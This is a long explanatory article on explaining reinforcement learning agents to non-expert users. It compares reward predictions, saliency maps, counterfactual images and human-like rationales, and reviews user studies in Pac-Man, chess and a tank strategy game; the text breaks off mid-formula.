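# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to end users: future rewards, input saliency, network internals and human-like rationales compared

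## What an explanation of a learning agent can be about, and how understanding is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts in some environment, such as a game, a road or a warehouse, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to explain to people why an agent acts as it does. Engineers want such explanations to find faults. End users are people without AI training who use or live with an agent and cannot retrain it, and they want explanations mainly to judge when to rely on it. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps users make that judgment, and most XRL papers contain no such experiment.

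### An agent that plays Pac-Man

Many XRL experiments use Pac-Man or its sequel, Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers a figure through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the figure eat ghosts too for a while. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used Ms. Pac-Man as a well-known game with several separate sources of reward.

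The agent's state is the information it has at one moment, here the picture on the screen. Its actions are the directions in which it can move. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number determined by rules the designers set in advance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Changing the rewards changes the policy the agent learns. Towers and colleagues gave one agent a point for every dot, which encourages it to clear the maze. Another agent lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its best policy was to get eaten quickly.

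For a tiny maze, a program could keep a table with an entry for every state and action. Pac-Man's screen has too many possible pictures for that, so a neural network replaces the table. In the deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, the network processes the picture through layers of adjustable numbers and outputs one number per action. The trained agent takes the action with the highest number.

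That number is the action's Q-value: the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward if it takes the action now and follows its policy from then on. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …]

where s is the state, a the action, r₁ the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. E marks an average over everything that chance could bring. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. During training the agent keeps correcting its estimates. After each step it compares the old Q-value with the reward it has just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the new state, and it moves the old value part of the way towards that sum.

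In an invented example with γ = 0.9, Pac-Man stands at a junction. It can turn left and eat two pieces of fruit worth 4 points each, on the first and second steps, or turn right and catch a ghost worth 10 points on the fifth step. Turning left is worth 4 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.6 and turning right is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56, so the agent turns left. With γ = 0.99, the fruit would be worth 7.96 and the ghost 9.61, so it would turn right.

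An end user who sees Q-values of 7.6 and 6.56 learns that the agent preferred left, but not why, because the totals don't show what rewards the agent expects or when. A 76 percent chance of 10 points on the first step, for example, would also give a Q-value of 7.6. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, proved that a Q-value can be broken up into the reward expected at each future step, which recovers at least part of this information.

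The estimate doesn't need to be right either. Towers recalls the fourth game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing agent, played against the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent, but it later resigned with the estimate below 20 percent. An explanation that reported the 70 percent would have been faithful, in the sense that it reflected what produced the agent's choices, even though the estimate was wrong.

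### Four explanations of one left turn

Suppose the user at the junction asks why Pac-Man went left. An explanation based on expected future rewards might say, "Left should bring 4 points on each of the next two steps, while right should bring 10 points, but only on the fifth step." Designers can also use reward decomposition, which splits the total by source, such as fruit and ghosts. They usually show the parts as bars.

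An answer based on input saliency would be a saliency map, which shows the agent's input with the parts that most affect its output highlighted. Here, the map might highlight the fruit brightly and the ghost faintly. The user has to work out what the fruit has to do with turning left.

An explanation of network internals describes the activations, learned features, concepts or plans inside the network, such as "A group of units that responds to food within two squares was strongly active, and it raised the value of turning left." Rationale alignment explains an agent by the reasons a person playing the game would give, such as "I went for the fruit because it was right next to me and the ghost might have got away." The term also covers showing how far the agent's reasons match a person's.

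Explanations based on network internals and human-like rationales both face persistent doubts. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) discuss a method that draws on a network's internal activity and computes clusters from the agent's behaviour. They remark that these clusters could tell users without a machine learning background very little. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn against rationales that are plausible but not valid, because they may raise people's trust without reflecting how the agent decides. Both worries are reasonable, but the surveys present them as arguments, and an experiment could settle whether end users are actually confused or misled.

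All four answers above are about a single move, so they are local explanations. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for example by showing clips of the agent's typical play, and can have any of the same four subjects.

This four-way split is one of several ways to classify explanation methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on a scheme. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (the policy, a stretch of behaviour or one action) and then by how they explain it. Milani and colleagues use three classes: the features of the state that affected an action, the training experience and environment behind the behaviour, and the long-term policy. Their scheme puts saliency maps and natural-language rationales in the same class and reward decomposition in another. Cheng and colleagues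 divide methods by whether they single out features, moments in play, training data or the model itself. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the categories model, reward, state and task. Most of these schemes are based on the components of reinforcement learning, which suits a researcher looking for a technique. End users are more likely to notice whether they are told about rewards, shown a picture, told about a network or given a reason.

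### Who the explanation is for

A developer who learns that Pac-Man undervalues distant ghosts can change the rewards or train the agent for longer. An end user can only rely on the agent, step in or switch it off, and so mainly needs to know roughly what the agent is trying to achieve and where it is likely to fail. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) make the same distinction in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that an explanation built for debugging may help a researcher without helping end users trust the agent as much as it deserves. Regulators and business owners have other needs. For consumers, Towers asks for explanations that are easy to understand but still accurate about how the model decides, and these two demands conflict.

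Researchers are often poor judges of what outsiders will understand. Miller and colleagues made this point in 2017 by comparing explainable AI without user surveys to "inmates running the asylum". According to Towers, researchers often don't state in their papers whom an explanation is for. He also knew of no survey in which researchers were the test audience for a debugging method.

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) recruited both seven developers of reinforcement learning models and seven end users of the models those developers had built. The participants worked with a simulated driving task and the strategy game StarCraft II. With seven people in each group, the study could reveal only very large differences between developers and end users.

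More often, researchers test explanations on members of the public in place of end users. Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing site and paid them £5 each for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes. Most such participants lack a developer's training, but they also have no stake in the agent and have not spent weeks using it. An explanation they can't follow in a quarter of an hour might become clear with practice.

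### How researchers test understanding

Towers adopts a definition of explainability from a 2020 survey by Puiutta and Veith. A method must extract an explanation of the model's decisions and present it so that non-experts understand it and can predict what the model will do. Computer tests can check the first requirement. Cheng and colleagues describe tests in which researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance collapses. If it does, the explanation was probably faithful. No person takes part, so these tests don't measure whether anyone would understand the explanation.

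To test understanding, researchers need some access to a participant's mental model, the person's own picture of how the agent works. In the most common objective test, the participant sees a state and an explanation and predicts the agent's next action, which the researcher checks against the policy. This works in almost any environment, but Gyevnar and Towers also list its faults. The answer can be easy to guess, as in a Pac-Man corridor with only two ways to go, and the explanation must not mention the action. Agents also commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a correct guess about one of them may show little grasp of the whole.

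Goal identification works on a longer time scale. Researchers train several agents in the same game with different rewards, show the participant an explanation of one of them, and ask what that agent is trying to achieve. The researchers know the right answer because they set the rewards. Each goal requires a separately trained agent, and the goals must be distinct, because an agent rewarded for hunting ghosts and one rewarded only for surviving will both head for an energy pill. Tests of intermediate goals would fall between the two scales, but there is no agreed definition of an agent's "true" sub-goal. Researchers can also ask what would have to change on the screen for the agent to act differently. This test is hard to use with counterfactual explanations, which show exactly such changes and so tend to give away the answer.

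Participants can also describe the agent in their own words. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II and then saw new behaviour. They predicted the agent's next action, then typed explanations into a box with no word limit. The researchers wanted the explanations and used the prediction task only to get participants to reason about the agent. They sorted 240 of the explanations by content. Free description can reveal misunderstandings that no multiple-choice question anticipated, but someone has to interpret the answers, which makes the results less objective.

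Researchers also ask people how well they understood, typically on a five-point scale. Such self-ratings are common and easy to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers think the field relies on them far too much. They argue that a rating records the user's opinion, while researchers usually claim that the explanation works. Ratings may also vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it, which makes results hard to reproduce. And researchers regularly declare success on good ratings without having tested the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability" instead, meaning an explanation's power to affect what people do.

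Towers and colleagues found some direct evidence that people's ratings of their own understanding do not track how accurately they identify an agent's goals. The same participants did both, identifying goals and rating the explanations.

Still, the argument has limits for end users. Gyevnar and Towers work through two purposes, debugging and human-agent teamwork, and someone who just wants to know whether to leave the machine alone is doing neither. People may also ignore an explanation they dislike, even if it scores well. Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings matter for adoption and recommend collecting both kinds of measure, partly to see whether they agree. Agreement matters because a user who is confident but wrong may be worse off than one who had no explanation.

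### Control groups and chance levels

Researchers need a control group that sees the agent's behaviour without an explanation to find out what the explanation adds. Suppose 60 percent of participants predict Pac-Man's next move correctly after seeing a saliency map. The map may not have helped them, because people know the game, they have just watched the agent play, and some moves are obvious. *Distal Explanations* included a control group: a third of its participants saw only the agent's behaviour, while the rest also received one of two kinds of explanation.

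A control group can also reveal that an explanation does harm. Towers recounts a 2020 experiment by Puri, Gupta and colleagues in which 40 fairly strong chess players solved puzzles, either unaided or with one of three kinds of saliency map marking the important pieces. Players got 56.7 percent right unaided, 72.4 percent with the team's own map and 24.6 percent with one of the older maps. They were also slower with that older map, taking 102 seconds per puzzle compared with 78 unaided. Without the unaided group, the older map would have looked like the least helpful of the three rather than harmful.

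*Decisions that Explain Themselves* compared its system with an earlier method that also produced explanations in words. Such a comparison can show which method is better, but not whether either is better than no explanation.

Some studies compare their results with chance, the score that random guessing would produce. In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, which had four possible goals, chance was 25 percent. That study had no group without an explanation. The closest condition to this was a sentence naming the agent's next move. Gyevnar and Towers advise researchers to include a "No Explanation" condition in any study, but accept a sentence of this kind as a possible substitute.

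Chance is a weaker baseline than a control group because people do not guess at random. Given only that sentence, participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, where guessing evenly among the options would have produced 100. Someone who ignored the explanation and favoured "survive" at that rate would be right about the surviving agent 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, without understanding anything. A control group has the same biases, so comparing against it cancels them out.

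Few papers test their explanations with people. A 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues covered 74 XRL papers, and only 16 of them included a user study, as Towers and colleagues report. Other counts are a little higher. Towers and colleagues found a study with people in 14 of 43 papers, and an earlier survey by Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25, a figure cited in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Drawing on more than 18,000 papers, *Fewer Than 1%* reports that only 0.7 percent of the past decade's work on explainable AI as a whole tested its methods with people. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since surveys compiled by hand favour better-known work. Even the 16 papers with user studies in Milani's survey are hard to compare, because they evaluated explanations in widely different ways.

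## Highlighting what the agent looks at: experiments with Pac-Man

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) write in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that saliency maps are the most common kind of explanation for agents that learn from pictures. A saliency map shows how strongly the network's output depends on each part of the screen. People often describe this as where the agent is "looking", although the network receives the whole screen at once. Researchers measure the dependence in several ways, and the resulting maps can disagree.

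### How to compute a saliency map

Early work on deep reinforcement learning mostly used gradients. Take the picture on the screen and the action a that the agent chose. For pictures s that differ very little from this one, the Q-value is almost a straight-line function of the pixels:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b

Here w holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the Q-value changes as that pixel gets brighter, and b is a constant. Pixels with large numbers in w appear bright in the map. The method is fast and exactly defined, but its maps are hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that following the gradient tends to produce pictures that could never occur in the game. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made a gradient map of a Ms. Pac-Man agent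 about to turn right and got a vague bright region that didn't show which objects mattered.

The alternative is to alter part of the picture and measure how the network's outputs change. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small round patch and compare the outputs with those for the original picture. The patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for all the actions. They repeat this at every fifth pixel and overlay the results on the game in colour. They chose blurring because a plain grey square would add edges and colours to which the network might react. Blurring a ball leaves it in the picture but can make its exact position harder to detect.

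Iyer and colleagues measure saliency by removing whole objects from the screen. Their program finds the ghosts, pellets and cherries by comparing the screen with stored images of each, then paints over one object at a time in the background colour. An object's saliency is the Q-value of the chosen action with the object present minus that action's Q-value with the object gone. Positive saliency means the object was good for the agent, and negative saliency means it was bad.

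Both of these methods can highlight things that have little to do with the choice. In a chess position that Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Explain Your Move*, White's best move is a bishop move in which the white queen plays no part. Removing the queen still makes White's position much worse, so both older methods mark the queen as important. The team's own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to keep only what bears on the chosen action. It works in four steps:

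1. Turn the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, where the share of action a is exp(Q(a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions.
2. Remove a feature and measure Δp, the amount by which the chosen action's share falls. If every Q-value drops equally, Δp is zero.
3. Compare the other actions' shares among themselves before and after the removal. The difference D (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if nothing has changed among them. Set K = 1/(1 + D), which shrinks from 1 towards 0 as D grows.
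4. Combine the two as S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either K or Δp is low.

The junction from the Pac-Man example can show the difference. Left was worth 7.6 and right 6.56. Suppose there is also a path down, worth 5, with a ghost in it. The example below uses invented numbers to apply each formula to the same three removals.

| What disappears | Effect on the Q-values | Squared change over all actions | Object saliency for "left" | SARFA for "left" |
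|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest fruit | Left falls from 7.6 to 3.6 | 8 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Score display | All three fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ghost in the lower corridor | Down rises from 5 to 8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.41 |

The score display may help the network estimate how well the game is going, but it doesn't favour any direction, so SARFA doesn't highlight it. In practice, Huber and colleagues found that the other methods they tested regularly highlighted the score, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. Object saliency doesn't highlight the ghost at all, and SARFA rates it lower because removing it changes the balance between the other two actions. Yet a person might well say, "I went left because there was a ghost below." SARFA also can't show that an empty space matters, because it works by removing things, though Puri and colleagues note that empty squares are often important in chess.

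Huber and colleagues tested five methods for faithfulness on Pac-Man and three other Atari games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. The blur maps changed little when the output layer was scrambled, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. In another test, they hid the whole screen, uncovered it a few pixels at a time, most salient first, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. When the hidden pixels were black, SARFA scored best on Pac-Man, with 1.7 compared with 0.06 for a random map. When they were random colours, the same SARFA maps scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. No method did well on every version of the test. A map therefore depends partly on how the researcher chose to alter the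 picture, which an end user cannot know.

### Predicting Pac-Man's next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh, who watched clips on a projector and wrote their answers on paper. The first task tested whether people could connect a map with the game. Participants watched a five-second clip twice, saw three frames of an object saliency map, and judged whether the frames came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the frames did come from it. In the rest, they came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently, so participants couldn't tell the answer from his position alone.

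Participants were right 61.0 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They improved from 56.5 percent in the first half to 65.5 percent in the second, which suggests that people can learn to read these maps but need more than 20 trials to do so.

The second task used ten clips, each of which stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three ordinary screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the same three moments as object saliency maps. Both groups had to predict which way Pac-Man would go and say why. The saliency group predicted 58.0 percent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 percent, which was not a significant difference.

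The saliency group saw maps instead of screenshots. The maps showed which objects raised or lowered the value of the move, but they left out the walls and made it hard to tell what each object was. Iyer and colleagues suggest this partly explains the result, because each group had information the other lacked and the two kinds turned out to be equally useful. They also blame too little training and the limits of testing people in a group, and they expected a better tutorial to help. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either. The experiment was also small. Assuming equal groups of 20, the reported spread of scores is compatible with an effect between a loss of about six percentage points and a gain of about nine.

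The averages hide large differences between clips. In one clip, Pac-Man was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry or carry on towards some pellets. Among people who saw screenshots, 75 percent predicted that he would go for the cherry, while 60 percent of those who saw the maps correctly predicted that he would carry on down. Here the map corrected the natural assumption that a player would want the cherry. The saliency group did significantly better on this clip and one other, and the screenshot group did better on a third. But with ten clips compared, none of these three differences remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Iyer and colleagues suggest using maps for moves that people can't predict from the screen, but someone would first have to work out which moves those are.

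The best result for saliency with people is still the chess experiment described earlier, in which SARFA maps helped players solve more puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about learning agents than it looks. The maps were made for Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible moves, judges positions with hand-built rules and did not learn from rewards. The players were also solving the puzzles, not predicting the program's moves, so a map of the pieces behind the right move worked as a hint. The results for the older maps, made by Iyer and colleagues' method, are also unclear, because the table in Puri and colleagues' paper shows players doing worse with them than with no map, while the text describes them as marginally better than no map.

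### Reading too much into a map

When a saliency map highlights a ghost, the user still has to work out why. The agent may be fleeing the ghost, hunting it or only using it as a landmark. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that even researchers interpret saliency maps in ways they haven't tested. In 11 papers that used the maps to explain agents, they found 46 claims about behaviour. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three claims came with any further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

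Atrey and colleagues make such stories testable by writing them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain idea, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then use versions of Atari games in which a researcher can move any object and the game redraws the screen, so the altered picture is one the game could really produce. If the story is right, the saliency map should change accordingly.

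Atrey and colleagues' best-known test uses Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball up behind it, where it scores quickly. The saliency map lights up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. The saliency around the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The agent's response depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it hadn't learned a general strategy of aiming at tunnels.

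The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. On the saliency maps, the score was often as bright as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes made the agent play worse, to different degrees, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same, so the maps did not reveal the change in play. In the other test, enemies seemed to grow brighter as they came closer, which suggested that the agent had learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, brightness had little or no relationship to distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on it.

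These results do not show that the maps highlighted the wrong pixels. In Breakout, the pixels around the original tunnel did affect the output, and the mistake was in the interpretation about tunnels. The experiments covered only two games and one kind of agent, and included no end users. Still, Milani and colleagues cite this work in their survey when they call saliency insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning, because the conclusions people draw from it are so subjective.

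The main reply is that a map can be useful without being a complete explanation. Atrey and colleagues accept this and recommend using maps to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test. Greydanus and colleagues had already done something similar with Ms. Pac-Man. Their maps suggested that several half-trained agents weren't tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero for being caught, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

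Greydanus and colleagues also showed that a map can help non-experts when the fault is visible on the screen. They trained a Breakout agent to rely on "hint pixels", small marks at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, alongside a normal agent that played about equally well. They showed both agents to 31 students, first without maps and then with them. The share who judged the normal agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent. The study had no separate control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same videos twice. But many students gave the right reason for changing their minds, writing that the other agent was watching "the green dots".

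*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier saliency work on agents as mainly exploratory and aims to be more systematic by measuring how patterns of attention develop. This helps people who can run further tests, but an end user who forms a hypothesis from a saliency map usually can't move the ghosts to check it.

### Showing a changed picture instead

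A counterfactual explanation does some of that checking for the user. In an example from *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. Either the agent is avoiding a ghost, or it hasn't recognised the path. The explanation is a second picture, almost identical but without the ghost, in which the agent goes straight for the pill, which shows that it was avoiding the ghost.

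To make such pictures, Huber and colleagues have a trained agent play, then label each screen with the action it chose. They remove duplicates and balance the number of screens per action. Then they train two neural networks against each other. The generator takes a screen and a desired action, such as "right", and redraws the screen to look like one where the agent would go right. The discriminator is trained to distinguish redrawn screens from real ones and to identify the action each belongs to. The generator must also be able to turn the redrawn screen back into the original, which discourages irrelevant changes. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it works on an agent that someone else has already trained.

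However, this method often fails. When Huber and colleagues fed the redrawn Pac-Man screens back to the agents, the agents chose the intended action in only 46 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the agent. An older method from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) achieved 20 to 28 percent on the same agents.

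For the user study, the researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One used the game's normal scoring, in which eating ghosts after they turn blue earns the most points. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for each step it survived. Participants recruited online saw five typical moments from each agent's play, with the action it took. A control group of 30 saw nothing else. Another 28 also saw altered pictures made by the older method, and 23 saw pictures made by the new one, with a slider that gradually turned the original into the altered version. For each agent, participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, though choosing Pac-Man never counted against them.

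The control group averaged 0.8 out of three points, the group with the older method 1.18 and the group with the new method 1.65. The new method was significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). Uneven exclusions make the result a little less certain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at the altered pictures. That rule could not apply to the control group, which lost nobody. The group with the new method lost seven people, and those who remained in it may have been more attentive than the control group.

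Understanding the strategies better didn't help people choose between agents. For each pair, participants chose which agent they would want to play for them if they needed points, and which if they needed to survive. The three groups did not differ significantly. The researchers think the choice was difficult because it required knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer also scores more, so an end user who correctly sees that an agent avoids ghosts can still wrongly pick it to score points. The surviving agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the normal agent lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036.

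The pictures did not make people more satisfied. Participants who saw the older method's pictures rated their explanations 3.20 out of 5, significantly lower than the 3.77 given by the control group, which had no explanations. Those who saw the new method's pictures understood the agents better than the control group but were no more satisfied, so satisfaction ratings alone would have missed the benefit. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures, and the extra effort of interpreting them may also have put people off.

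### Why a changed picture might teach more

Nobody in the GANterfactual-RL study saw a saliency map, so the claim that people learn more from altered pictures depends on comparing separate experiments. Huber and colleagues compare their result with a similar study in which people with saliency maps earned 37 percent of the available points. They report 50 percent for their own study, though 1.65 out of 3 is 55 percent. The participants and the details differed, so the gap is only suggestive. It is still surprising, because both studies tested how well people understood agents' strategies, and saliency maps should be good for picking out the important objects.

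One likely reason is that a changed picture shows how an object affects the agent, not only that it does. A highlighted ghost looks the same whether the agent is chasing it or running away. If the ghost disappears and the agent then heads for the pill, the user can see that the ghost had been keeping the agent away. Iyer and colleagues' maps carry some of this information in the sign of each object's saliency, but users must learn to read the shading. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *GANterfactual* about programs that classify medical images. Highlighting marks an area, but the relevant information often lies in the area's texture or structure, which an altered image can show directly.

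An altered picture also resembles one of Atrey and colleagues' experiments with the result included, since it shows that the agent acts differently when, for example, a ghost is changed. This leaves users with less to invent when they explain the agent's behavior. But it holds only if the agent would in fact act differently, and on Huber and colleagues' test screens it often didn't. If the pictures in their study were typical, about half of the examples participants saw were false, yet participants still learned something true about the agents' strategies. Perhaps the objects that changed were informative even when the change wasn't enough to alter the action. In that case, the pictures would help people identify what matters to an agent, but relying on any one of them to predict a particular move would be risky.

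Later work supports the idea under favourable conditions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot failed to make coffee. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. This group identified the cause 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for the control group and about 6 percent expected by chance. Unlike Huber and colleagues' participants, they were also more satisfied than the control group, and they found the task less demanding.

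The researchers deliberately trained each robot in a single unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed one object. The generated picture came from a model trained in that same kitchen, so comparing it with the snapshot was much like playing spot the difference. The task also required exactly the information the picture provided, which may be why people liked the picture. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single normal layout to show.

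## Reward predictions and saliency maps tested in a strategy game

The saliency experiments above didn't show participants the rewards an agent expected, so they can't show which kind of explanation teaches people more. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps and reward predictions on the same agent. People who saw both described the agent better than a control group who saw neither, but they didn't clearly predict its behavior better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reported the same experiment at greater length and added data on how hard the explanations were to use.

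### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

In reward decomposition, designers sort the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, and the agent learns a separate value for each type. For a type c, Q_c(s, a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from rewards of that type. Every reward belongs to one of the types, so the parts add up to the whole:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

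Suppose a tank can attack to the north or to the south, with these invented values:

| | Damage to enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack north | +100 | −60 | 40 |
| Attack south | +50 | −5 | 45 |
| South minus north | −50 | +55 | +5 |

The agent attacks south. The parts of its reward prediction, usually drawn as bars, show that attacking north offered twice as much reward for damaging enemies, but that the agent chose south to avoid harming its friends.

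*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people the bottom row, the difference between two actions. With many types of reward this row also becomes hard to read, so the paper introduced a shorter version. Suppose south is ahead by 30, 20 and 8 on three types of reward and behind by 25, 10 and 4 on three others. The disadvantages add up to 39. The advantages of 30 and 20 are enough to outweigh them, so the explanation leaves out the 8. It then includes only as many disadvantages as it needs to show that the 30 alone would not be enough. These are the 25 and the 10, so it leaves out the 4. The paper demonstrated the method for reinforcement learning practitioners and did not test it on end users.

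The parts make sense together only if they all describe the same future. In an older method, the agent learned the value for each type as if it would go on to collect as much of that type as possible. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way in a small grid world with gold bars and a treasure chest. It ended up next to the treasure, pushing against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent predicted that by waiting it would get the treasure and some gold as well, though its actual policy collected neither. A bar chart of the predicted reward of each type made the mistake easy to find, because it showed gold the agent was never going to collect.

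### Four groups and 14 decisions

Anderson and colleagues built a game, later known as Four Towers, in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants. The quadrants contain forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some hostile and some friendly. At each decision, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to friends or its own tank. The first attack in the experiment earned 21 points for damaging a target and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

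The agent learned separate values for six types of reward, which covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. With four possible attacks, a full set had 24 reward bars. For the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend. The maps were shown in a row of five, each for a different kind of information.

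The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. A control group of 31 saw only the game map, the agent's attacks and the score. In addition to these, 31 people saw saliency maps, 32 saw reward bars, and 30 saw both. In a 20-minute tutorial, the researchers described the saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall" and the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score.

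Everyone then went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, participants looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They saw the attack and any explanation of it only after answering, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

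### Who described the agent best

The researchers scored these descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions. A participant earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2 percent of the time. One of them then coded the rest.

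The combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). Judging from the published statistics, the gap was about 23 points, which is large for a two-hour session. The difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the six possible pairwise comparisons between groups.

To look at each kind of explanation separately, the researchers pooled the groups. The 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than the 62 who did not (p = .0123). The 61 people who saw saliency maps, with or without bars, scored somewhat higher than the other 63, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .0858).

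The pooled result for reward bars doesn't show that bars alone beat no explanation, because nearly half of the people who saw bars also saw saliency maps. Suppose the control, saliency and reward-bar groups had each averaged 40 points, and the group that saw both bars and maps had averaged 60. People with bars would have averaged about 50 points and those without bars 40, even though bars alone had added nothing.

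Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to improve significantly on the control group. This holds in their sample but doesn't show that either explanation is useless alone. With about 31 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gain only if it was around 22 points or more. If bars alone had raised scores by 10 points, the researchers would probably have missed it.

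Much of the advantage of reward bars came from one of the four ideas, that the agent maximises its score. Of the people who saw bars, 36 (58 percent) wrote this, compared with 10 (16 percent) of those who did not. At 25 points per mention, this difference accounts for about 10 points of the roughly 14-point gap between the pooled groups. The tutorial had already told people with bars that the agent predicted its future score, so some of them may have repeated this. Still, it is important for end users to know that an agent pursues points and protects its friends only as far as its score requires.

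### What the bars and maps revealed

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent. Its bars showed large expected losses from damage to friends, even for attacks on enemies, although it never seemed to attack a friend when it could attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". One participant wrote that the agent seemed afraid of reaching a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to damage its own side.

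This exaggerated fear came from the way the agent learned. During training, an agent has to try some actions at random to find out what they bring. This one began by acting randomly most of the time and was still doing so about one time in ten at the end. Its learning method, called SARSA, updates each part of the Q-value after every action:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α(R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′))

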